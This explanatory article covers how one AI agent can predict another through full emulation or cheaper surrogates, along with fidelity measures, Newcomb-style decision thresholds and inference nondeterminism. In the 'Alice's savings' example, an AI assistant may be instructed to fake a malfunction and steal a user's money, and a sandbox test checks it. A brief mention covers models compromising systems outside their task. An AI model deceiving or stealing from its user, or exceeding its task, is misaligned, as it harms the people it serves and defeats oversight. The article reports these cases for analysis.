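# Full emulation versus cheap surrogate models for predicting another AI agent

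## What are the ways for one AI agent to predict another?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal, often one that a user states in ordinary language, using tools such as a memory, a computer interface or a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists software engineering, research and customer service among the tasks developers have built agents for. Some of this work involves dealing with other agents, for instance in a negotiation, and then it helps to know what the other agent will do. People predict each other mostly from reputation and guesswork, but anyone who has a copy of a program can run it on the situation in question and see what it does.

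In *full emulation*, the predictor (the agent or system that makes the prediction and acts on it) runs the target (the agent whose behaviour is being predicted) with the target's own weights, instructions and tools. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. A predictor that can't access the weights, or would rather not spend the compute on a full run, can use a *surrogate*, which is any stand-in for the target that takes less compute to run or consult.

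### From language model to agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a function from text to a probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of one). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four words. Given "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, the software samples a token (picks one at random according to these probabilities), adds it to the end of the input and calls the function again.

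A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The network computes a raw score u for every token, and the software makes each token's probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, the four words have the probabilities above. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1, while at τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, in principle produces the same text from the same input on every run. Jurafsky and Martin explain that practitioners mostly avoid it because the text is generic and repetitive. The target agent is therefore usually a random process, and even a perfect predictor may only be able to give the probabilities of its possible outputs.

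A model alone only continues text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) says that the software around a model turns it into an agent. That software sends the model a prompt, carries out the action that the output specifies, appends the result to the input and calls the model again. The paper calls all of this software the harness, whereas *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the part that supplies tools and modules. The two overlap in practice, so "scaffold" here means the whole program that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory and runs it in a loop. An agent at a given moment then consists of a model, a scaffold and a context, which is all the text the model has as input at that point, from the standing instructions to the latest tool result.

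A copy of the weights is therefore not a full copy of the agent. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold (OpenCode) and 12% in another (Cursor), although Gertler and colleagues caution that the comparison did not equalise computing effort. They also cite preliminary evidence that the set-up can change how an agent behaves. OpenAI measured how readily its models would compromise computer systems outside the assigned task, and found that the rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the scaffold and instructions used in production than in the research set-up. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) similarly disputes the assumption that a bare model's answers to questions show how an agent built on it will behave. Some agents also edit their own tools and configuration during a run, so a predictor needs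 the version of the scaffold in use at the moment of the decision.

### Four things to predict

Predicting what the target will do can mean predicting its next token, its next action (such as a single search or email), its final decision, or its trajectory, which is the full sequence of its reasoning, actions and observations in one run.

Suppose a company's agent must approve or reject a $900 invoice under a $500 spending limit. On Monday it opens the invoice first and then the spending policy. On Tuesday, given the same task, it opens the policy first, also checks the supplier's history, and words its reply differently. It rejects the invoice both times. Anyone who knew the two amounts could have predicted the rejection, though not which files the agent would open or in what order.

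An AI agent given the same task several times doesn't always act the same way. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as scheduling and email search, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. The agents used the tools in much the same order each time (an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 is identical). The arguments they passed to the tools varied more (0.69), and their final texts matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences in ten runs of the same question, depending on the model, and notes that two runs can reach the same answer by different sequences.

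A predictor that gets the trajectory right also gets the decision right, because the trajectory includes the decision, but the reverse does not hold. Some decisions still depend on the trajectory. If the spending policy were vague, the verdict on the invoice could depend on which precedent the agent happened to open, and the predictor would again have to forecast which files the agent opens. Yagubyan found that the overlap in tool arguments fell from 0.72 on well-specified tasks to 0.52 on ambiguous ones.

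### The methods, from dearest to cheapest

An exact copy takes about as many computing resources to run as the target. Compressing the copy reduces the memory it needs. The usual technique, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, and leaves the network's structure unchanged. Its most common form needs no further training.

A distilled student is a separate network, usually a smaller one, trained to reproduce the target's probabilities. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method. The trainer feeds the same inputs to the target (the "teacher") and the student, then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the cross-entropy between their output distributions, which is smallest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. The student therefore gets information about the less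 likely tokens as well as the most likely one. An imitator gets less information because it is trained on text the target has produced, which records one sampled token at each position and no probabilities.

Role-play requires no training. The predictor gives another language model a description of the target, perhaps with its instructions and a few transcripts, and asks what the target would do. A statistical fit to past behaviour usually takes the least compute. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) applies this method to bargaining games. A model designed for tables of data receives labelled rows from many earlier agents and a handful of games by the new target, then forecasts whether the target will accept the current offer and what it will offer next. The new targets are 91 agents that students built at a hackathon. They all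 share one language model and differ in their prompts, control logic and fallback rules, so a copy of the model's weights would not be enough to tell them apart.

Much depends on what the predictor can get hold of.

| Method | Access to the target | Work before the first prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Weights, or use of the same model version; instructions, tools and context | Rebuilding the scaffold |
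| Compressed copy | Weights; instructions, tools and context | Converting the weights, rebuilding the scaffold |
| Distilled student | Output probabilities on many inputs, from the weights or from queries that return them | A training run |
| Imitator | Queries that return text, or a large stock of transcripts | Collecting outputs, then a training run |
| Role-play by another model | A description, the instructions or a few transcripts | Writing a prompt |
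| Statistical fit | Transcripts or a record of past decisions | Fitting a small model |

Companies that sell a model's output often keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot compress the model. They can sometimes still run an exact copy on the seller's machines, if they know the scaffold and can rent the same model version. The price ranking is only approximate, because role-play by a very large model may cost more per question than a small student, whose main cost is training. A compressed copy, a student or an imitator replaces only the model. To forecast a long run, the predictor still has to put a scaffold around it and supply the tool results.

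### Fidelity

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a stand-in's outputs match the target's, whether or not those outputs are correct, so a faithful stand-in repeats the target's mistakes. Stanton and colleagues had to separate fidelity from performance on the task because some of the image classifiers they trained to imitate teachers of identical design became more accurate than their teachers. Those students must have imitated their teachers imperfectly, since a perfect copy would have had the same accuracy.

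Two models can have equal scores and still disagree on many questions. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical model that scores 75% both before and after compression, even though 15% of its answers go from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. They also prove a general bound on how much two models' correct answers overlap. For example, if each model answers 60% of the questions correctly, both could be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of them.

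High agreement can also make a surrogate look better than it is, because two accurate systems will often agree simply because both are right. Stanton and colleagues consider three independently trained classifiers with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The most accurate one must agree with the 75% classifier on at least 70% of cases, but can agree with the 55% classifier on at most 60%. To test whether a student model has learned anything specific to its teacher, they compare it with a student that learned from a different teacher.

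For distributions, the measure used most often below is total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference between two sets of probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Suppose a trading agent's next token is "hold" with probability 0.6, "sell" with 0.3 and "buy" with 0.1, and a surrogate gives the same tokens 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which sum to 0.4, so the distance is 0.2. This means that for any yes-or-no question about the token, the surrogate's probability is off by at most 0.2. A distance of 0 does not guarantee matching outputs, because the two tokens are sampled separately. Two independent draws from the trading agent's own distribution match with probability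 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 46%.

Now suppose the predictor cares only whether the agent will trade at all. The target holds with probability 0.6 and trades with probability 0.4, while the surrogate gives each 0.5. The distance drops to 0.1 because the surrogate's errors on "sell" and "buy" partly cancel. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) proves that merging outcomes like this never increases the distance. The paper states the result for tokens and answers, but the same proof applies to trajectories and decisions. This supports the invoice example, because by this measure a surrogate is never worse at predicting the decision than the trajectory, and it may be far better.

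Their measurements on compressed models show how wide the gap can be. Cutting the weights of one model, Teuken-7B, to 4 bits barely changed its accuracy on a test of physical common sense, from 68.9% to 68.7%. The distance between the original's and the copy's next-token distributions was 0.56, yet only 4.84% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The theorem does not link these two figures directly, because the first describes the distribution over the whole vocabulary after the prompt and the second describes the choice between complete answers. This copy could serve a predictor that needs the answer much better than one that needs the text.

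### Newcomb's problem, the copies' dilemma and Alice's savings

Philosophers considered how a predicted agent should act long before anyone could copy one. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a person may take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw the person taking only that box, and left it empty if it foresaw the person taking both. Taking only the opaque box thus pays $1,000,000 or nothing, and taking both pays $1,001,000 or $1,000. Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability given the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the opaque box alone is worth $990,000 on average and both boxes $11,000, so under this theory the person should take only the opaque box. Causal decision theory counts only what the act can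 bring about. The choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both always yields $1,000 more, so under this theory the person should take both. The two theories also disagree at much lower accuracies. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the person's thoughts, which would make it a case of full emulation.

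In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players are exact copies of one agent, the evidential view recommends cooperating, because cooperation is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too, which makes the choice one between 3 points and 1. The causal view recommends defecting, because neither player's choice affects the other's, and defecting earns 2 more points against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, which describes the players as "psychological twins", credits Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and David Lewis, with the observation that each twin faces a Newcomb problem, with the other's choice in place of the contents of the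 box. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes the copies' case among its multiple-choice questions for language models.

Both puzzles take the point of view of the agent being predicted, but *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example from the predictor's point of view. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company named Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to defect by faking a malfunction and stealing the entire $150,000. Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and see whether it will cooperate or defect. The AI either cannot tell that it is in the sandbox or cannot act on that knowledge.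 Alice can give the AI her savings without testing it, keep them in the bank, or pay for the test before deciding.

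## How accurate must a predictor be before its prediction matters?

For an agent that follows evidential decision theory, a prediction matters once the agent's choice is strong enough evidence of what the predictor forecast. How strong the evidence must be depends on the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor slightly better than a coin toss is enough.

### The threshold in Newcomb's problem

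Let a be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing (taking only the opaque box) when the target will one-box. Let b be the probability of the same forecast when the target will take both boxes. Let M be the large prize and t the small one.

A target that one-boxes finds the large prize with probability a, so one-boxing is worth aM on average. A target that takes both boxes finds the large prize with probability b and gets the small one in any case, which makes bM + t. Evidential decision theory therefore favours one-boxing when aM > bM + t, or

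a − b > t/M

With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the right-hand side is 0.001. If the predictor has the same accuracy R for both kinds of target, then a = R and b = 1 − R, so the condition becomes 2R − 1 > 0.001, or R > 50.05%. Causal decision theory has no threshold here because it recommends taking both boxes at any accuracy.

The predictor must be more accurate when the gap between the prizes is smaller. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) works through a version with prizes of $10 and $1 and a predictor that is right 80% of the time. One-boxing yields $8 on average, and taking both boxes yields $3. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher average payoff at any accuracy above 55%.

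Nozick thought the puzzle needed a nearly infallible predictor, and presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes. But at 60%, taking one box pays $600,000 on average and taking both pays $401,000, and Neal expects that many people would take only one. Philosophers still tend to write about predictors that are right at least 90% of the time. High accuracy does make it harder for people to suspect that they are unpredictable, as Neal points out, since a person facing a 90% predictor can more easily believe they are in the 10% it gets wrong than a person facing a 99.99% predictor can believe they are in the 0.01%.

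### The threshold in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the other player in a prisoner's dilemma runs a surrogate of the target and then copies the surrogate's choice. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let p be the probability that the surrogate's choice matches the target's, and assume p is the same whichever choice the target makes.

If the target cooperates, it gets 3 points with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 3p. If it defects, it gets 1 point with probability p and 5 otherwise, an average of 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, or p > 5/7, about 71%.

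A surrogate that is right 60% of the time therefore gives the target an evidential reason to one-box in the standard Newcomb problem, but not to cooperate here, because cooperating would earn 1.8 points on average and defecting would earn 2.6. The same surrogate would be accurate enough if the payoff for cooperating were high enough. The table gives the accuracy threshold for several sets of payoffs, assuming that the surrogate is equally accurate for both choices.

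| Problem | Payoffs | Accuracy needed | Is 60% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | $1,000,000 and $1,000 | 50.05% | Yes |
| Newcomb | $10 and $1 | 55% | Yes |
| Newcomb | $2,000 and $1,000 | 75% | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 71.4% | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 75% | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11, 10, 1, 0 | 55% | Yes |

Real surrogates are rarely equally accurate for both choices, and in the prisoner's dilemma the direction of the errors can matter a great deal. Let c be the probability that the other player cooperates if the target does, and d the probability that it cooperates if the target defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the target does better by cooperating when 3c > 1 + 4d. If targets cooperate half the time, a surrogate that correctly predicts every defector but only half of the cooperators is 75% accurate, and so is one that correctly predicts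 every cooperator but only half of the defectors. With the first surrogate (c = 0.5, d = 0), cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 1. With the second (c = 1, d = 0.5), both choices earn 3 points on average, so the target no longer has a reason to cooperate.

### Why raw accuracy can mislead

The quantity a − b in the Newcomb threshold is the predictor's *discrimination*, or how much more often it forecasts an act when the target will do it than when it will not. A predictor can be very accurate and still have zero discrimination. If 90% of agents one-box, a predictor that always forecasts one-boxing is right 90% of the time, but a = b = 1. A target that knows this can count on finding $1,000,000 whatever it does, so even under evidential decision theory it should take both boxes and collect the extra $1,000.

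Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker making the opposite assumption about people. Stalnaker's first reaction to the problem was that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by forecasting that choice for everyone, again without distinguishing those who take both boxes from those who take one.

One of Neal's worked examples shows how much overall accuracy and discrimination can differ. In a population with two categories of people, 80% belong to the first, where 5% one-box, and 20% belong to the second, where 55% one-box. A predictor that forecasts the more common choice in each category is right about 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. Its overall accuracy is 87%, only two points better than forecasting "both boxes" for everybody, but its discrimination is about 0.63, compared with 0 for that uniform forecast. The predictor can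 also become equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers by sometimes forecasting one-boxing at random in the first category. Its accuracy is then 77% for each group, ten points below its previous overall accuracy, and its discrimination is still 0.54.

The same problem affects any test of a surrogate that measures only how often it agrees with the target. If an agent approves 95% of the invoices it sees, a surrogate that approves every invoice agrees with the agent 95% of the time but identifies none of the invoices the agent will reject.

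A further difficulty arises when the target chooses at random. In another of Neal's examples, half of the participants decide to one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that perfectly distinguishes the two groups and forecasts each group's more likely choice is right 80% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 already knows that the forecast was "one box", so the result of the random draw gives them no further information about the contents of the box.

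The same goes for AI agents that sample their output. If the predictor knows only the target's output probabilities, those probabilities are evidence about the forecast, but the particular output sampled is not.

### Newcomb problems with ordinary predictors

With a threshold of 50.05%, Newcomb's problem seems possible without science fiction, and Neal describes how someone could set one up today. The predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as their birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and then needs to know what share of each category one-boxes.

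The organisers must put a sample of people through what those people believe is the real problem, rather than ask them what they would choose, because what people say about a hypothetical choice may differ from what they would do with real money. No accurate predictor exists yet, so the organisers have to fake the evidence for one. If the categories turn out not to support the advertised accuracy, the organisers repeat the exercise with new people and a lower figure until the advertised accuracy matches what they can achieve. They can then make a true claim about the predictor to later participants. Neal remarks that the scheme calls for "ample funds and flexible ethical principles", but it needs no new technology.

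This predictor is the human counterpart of a statistical fit to past behaviour, and never runs anything resembling the participant's reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that people's choices are predictable enough for a prediction to matter. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky offered 40 participants a choice between taking one box, which held either 250 points or nothing, and taking both that box and a second one holding 20 points. They told participants that a computer program had forecast their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and that 92% of previous one-boxers had found the 250 points, against 17% of two-boxers. No such program existed, but 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. This gives a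 discrimination of 0.41, while a prediction needs only 0.08 to matter with these prizes. As Neal notes, the 0.41 is probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people on whom they measured it.

However good a predictor's record, a participant's choice is no evidence about the prediction if she can already work out what was predicted. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. If she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides anything. An AI agent would be in the same position if it knew its own instructions and what a surrogate forecasts for agents with those instructions.

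Partial knowledge has a smaller effect on how accurate a participant should expect the predictor to be. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor is 70% accurate overall, and a participant knows that they belong to a category containing a fifth of the population but not how its members tend to choose. They should estimate the predictor's accuracy in their own case at about 63%, which is still far above the threshold.

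### Should the prediction change the choice?

Whether a predictor crosses the evidential threshold matters only to an agent that accepts evidential reasoning. Neal argues that with predictors of this kind it is rational to take both boxes. The forecast and the choice are correlated because they share causes, such as upbringing, education or genes. If a participant knew which causes were at work, taking both boxes would clearly be better by $1,000. This is true for every possible set of causes, so Neal concludes that taking both boxes is also better for someone who doesn't know which causes are at work.

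To support this, Neal introduces an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everybody. It fills all the opaque boxes if most people would one-box, and leaves them all empty otherwise. Participants might know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. Someone who sees themselves as typical will treat their own choice as evidence of the majority's, so evidential decision theory favours one-boxing. But either every opaque box contains $1,000,000 or none does, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one.

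The forecast here is the same for everyone, as it was for the predictor that always forecast one-boxing, but this time participants don't know what it is. The a and b in the threshold are therefore the target's own probabilities, given all the information it has, and these can differ from the predictor's measured record.

Evidential decision theorists usually reply that one-boxers end up richer in the standard Newcomb problem. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argue that one-boxing has the better average return. They assume a 95% accurate predictor, but Neal observes that the argument works just as well at 51%, where one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers average $491,000.

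Ahmed also answers the argument from unknown causes. John Pollock imagines that a single gene explains both the forecast and the choice, and that the participant can take a test for it. Pollock says the participant should take both boxes whatever the result, and so should do the same without the test. Ahmed replies that these are two different problems. The choice is evidence about the box before the test but not afterwards, so different choices can be rational. Denying this would assume that evidence without causal influence is no reason to act, which is the point in dispute. Neal is unconvinced, and thinks people find the causal answer less obvious here only because the real causes would be numerous and obscure.

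The causal argument doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, so a more accurate statistical predictor would not settle this disagreement. That argument can change if the predictor simulates the target in detail, since the target might then be the simulation. Neal also leaves open whether the right choice for an AI is the same as for a human.

### Telling language models how similar they are

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports experiments on whether language models respond to evidence that another agent reasons as they do. Nine models played a prisoner's dilemma after reading that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to theirs. The prompt explained that the percentage measured how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem. It also instructed each model to maximise its own points and stated that the other agent had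 the same information. Each player received 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 3 and the cooperator 0. The researchers varied the similarity from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and collected ten decisions from each model at each step.

When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its decisions, and never at the highest scores. GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout.

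The similarity score at which a model should switch to cooperating depends on what "60% similar" means. Models that calculated an expected payoff usually assumed that the other agent would copy their choice with that probability and otherwise choose independently. The score then equals the discrimination c − d, and cooperation has the higher expected payoff above 50%. A few runs assumed that the other agent would otherwise do the opposite, which makes the score the probability of matching and raises the threshold to 75%. The observed range of 60% to 80% fits a mixture of the two readings, although caution or noise could also produce it.

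The models' responses to changes in the payoffs were also roughly consistent with the threshold. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. Raising the rewards for mutual cooperation and for defecting alone to 5 and 6 points lowered the threshold on the first reading to 20%, and raising them to 10 and 11 points lowered it to 10%. With these higher rewards, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%.

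Results in the other four games were more mixed. In a three-player public goods game, where each player decides whether to contribute to a shared pot, the calculated threshold was again 50%, but only Gemini contributed at high rates above it. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is already a stable outcome, the main effect was that low scores made models less likely to choose the risky cooperative option. In the game of chicken, almost any score made models more likely to give way. The traveler's dilemma, a price-setting game with four options, produced less consistent behaviour.

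The researchers made up the similarity scores in all these games. In a second set of experiments, they measured similarity using four question sets, covering personality, moral choices, Newcomb-like problems and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. One measure was the share of questions that two models answered the same way. For the other, one model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged how similar the two models were, without seeing its own answers.

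The two measures could give very different results. Models rarely gave the same answers on Humanity's Last Exam. They earned an average of 1.02 points when they played using that agreement rate, close to the score for constant defection, and 1.62 when they played using their own judgements on the same exam.

Neither measure captures the discrimination that the evidential argument needs. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, defected whatever score it was given, although its measured similarity to other models was at least 62%, apart from the agreement rate on Humanity's Last Exam. Another model's decision to cooperate was therefore no evidence that GPT-5.4 mini would cooperate too.

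Some models cooperated even when the score contained no evidence. In one condition, the prompt explained that the similarity came from coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had made and assigned to each agent. Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated these scores as noise, but at 100% they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Wording also affected cooperation. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference rather than similarity, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference.

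It is hard to tell from these results why the models cooperate. The researchers had another language model sort the written reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was prominent throughout, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. The argument that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. This pattern looks like evidential reasoning, but a model that had only learned to associate similarity with cooperation could write the same things. Counting written justifications also doesn't establish that they caused the choices.

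The same similarity score can also lead to different choices. In one run at 80% similarity, Claude calculated 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. In another run at 80%, it reasoned that two identical reasoners would both see that defecting is better whatever the other does, and defected.

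## How well does an exact copy predict its original?

Suppose a target cooperates with probability 0.7 in a certain prisoner's dilemma. A predictor runs an exact copy once and forecasts whatever the copy does. The forecast is right if both cooperate (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both defect (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so it is right 58% of the time. If the predictor instead runs the copy many times and forecasts the more common choice, it forecasts cooperation and is right 70% of the time.

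If a target takes one of two actions 70% of the time, no predictor can beat 70% accuracy without information about the target's random draw. This limit is the *noise ceiling*, the best score any predictor can reach when the target varies between identical runs. For a target that takes one of two actions with probability p, the ceiling is the larger of p and 1 − p. A single run of an exact copy matches the target with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at most 12.5 percentage points below the ceiling.

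A surrogate can reach the ceiling with very little information. If the target usually cooperates, a surrogate that always predicts cooperation is also right 70% of the time, more often than a single run of the exact copy. Running the copy many times has the added benefit of showing how likely the target is to cooperate. In the example of Alice's savings, she gains $25,000 if the AI cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects, so trusting it pays only if it cooperates more than 80% of the time. If it cooperates 70% of the time, "it will cooperate" is the best single forecast, but acting on that forecast would cost her $12,500 on average.

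How well an exact copy can predict its original varies a great deal between models. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers agreed. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was consistent on 79% of the questions and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B on 98%. At a temperature of 1, the figures were 50% and 94%. Individual answers can be unpredictable even when the overall score is stable. The base version of Llama-3-8B had almost the same accuracy in each of its ten runs at temperature 1, but was consistent on only 11% of the questions.

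### Sampling and rounding

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the randomness developers add on purpose by sampling tokens and the variation that hardware and serving software introduce by accident. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the randomness from sampling.

Sampling software generates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed. A copy with the same seed and exactly the same token probabilities will pick the same tokens as the target. Without the target's seed, a run of the copy is another independent draw.

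Running the copy at temperature zero doesn't solve this problem, because the target still samples. The copy can even predict the less likely outcome. Suppose an agent checking an invoice opens the supplier's history with probability 0.4, and the spending policy or the contract with probability 0.3 each. It approves the invoice if it opens the history and rejects it otherwise. A copy at temperature zero always opens the history and approves the invoice, although the target rejects it 60% of the time.

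The accidental variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still gives 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

A graphics processor gets the same result every time it repeats exactly the same matrix multiplication. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces most of the variation between runs to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch determines how its software divides up each sum. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, two parts of the processor may add one pair each, giving (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests,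 one part adds all four numbers in turn, giving ((a + b) + c) + d. The results may differ in their last digits, so a user's output can depend on how busy the server is.

These differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step of a response, which put a different token in the lead and changed the rest of the text. The request was running alone, and the variation came from one routine in the attention calculation. Repeated runs were identical once the researchers disabled that routine.

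Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

A predictor can introduce its own rounding differences by replaying a transcript. The target reads its prompt in one pass and then generates its output one token at a time, but a copy given the finished transcript reads all of it in one pass. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that the two procedures group the additions differently.

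Mixture-of-experts models have another weak point, the router, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called "experts". A tiny change in the router's scores can send a token to a different expert, which performs a different calculation. *Variational Routing* (2026) tested this sensitivity by adding random noise to a model's input. At the highest noise level, the experts chosen with and without noise had an average overlap of 0.53, where 1 means the same set. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that the effect depends strongly on the layer. Both experiments added noise deliberately, so they don't show how often ordinary rounding changes the choice of expert.

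Rounding changes the text much more often than it changes a short answer or action. When Qi and colleagues varied the other requests in a batch, an average of only 53% of the generated texts matched across several models and machines. In a separate test, changing the batch altered the function call in 2 of 188 requests. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the server's load changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

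### What deterministic serving fixes, and its cost

Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making every routine add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such *batch-invariant* routines, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman texts were identical. The method also works with sampling. *Batch Invariance*, a page in the documentation for the serving program vLLM, gives an example at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed.

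Deterministic serving is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and an improved version took 42. Zhao and colleagues measured a drop of up to 74% in the tokens a server produces per second. According to *LLM-42* (January 2026), a single user who needs determinism can slow down everyone else in the batch, cutting total output by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly limited deterministic serving to debugging and verification.

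The slowdown has shrunk quickly since then. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast routines but process each prompt separately and pad later batches to a fixed size. One step that took 19 milliseconds normally and 88 with batch-invariant routines took 33 with their method. Xin and colleagues instead hold constant only the choices that normally vary with the batch. Their system takes 4% to 17% longer per token than normal serving, while the built-in deterministic modes of two popular serving programs can take up to ten times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a leading open-weight model, reports using batch-invariant routines in both training and serving with minimal overhead. vLLM's developers still describe its version as a beta feature.

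Zhao and colleagues' guarantee of deterministic serving does not cover changes in hardware, software version, number format or the number of processors that share the model. A predictor that runs the target's weights on its own machines may therefore get different text. To reproduce a trajectory exactly, it needs the same serving set-up, the seed and identical results from every tool. Without the seed, determinism helps little, and the predictor has to estimate the target's probabilities from repeated runs.

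### How far apart identical agents drift

An agent's later actions depend on its earlier ones, so a small difference can grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems with automated tests. They tested each model with two scaffolds and at two temperatures (zero and its developers' recommended setting), and ran every combination ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories.

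In one of the scaffolds, two runs of the model DeepSWE typically diverged at the 5th token with sampling and at the 56th at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were the 9th and 32nd tokens. Temperature zero delayed the divergence by a few dozen tokens, in trajectories of a thousand tokens or more.

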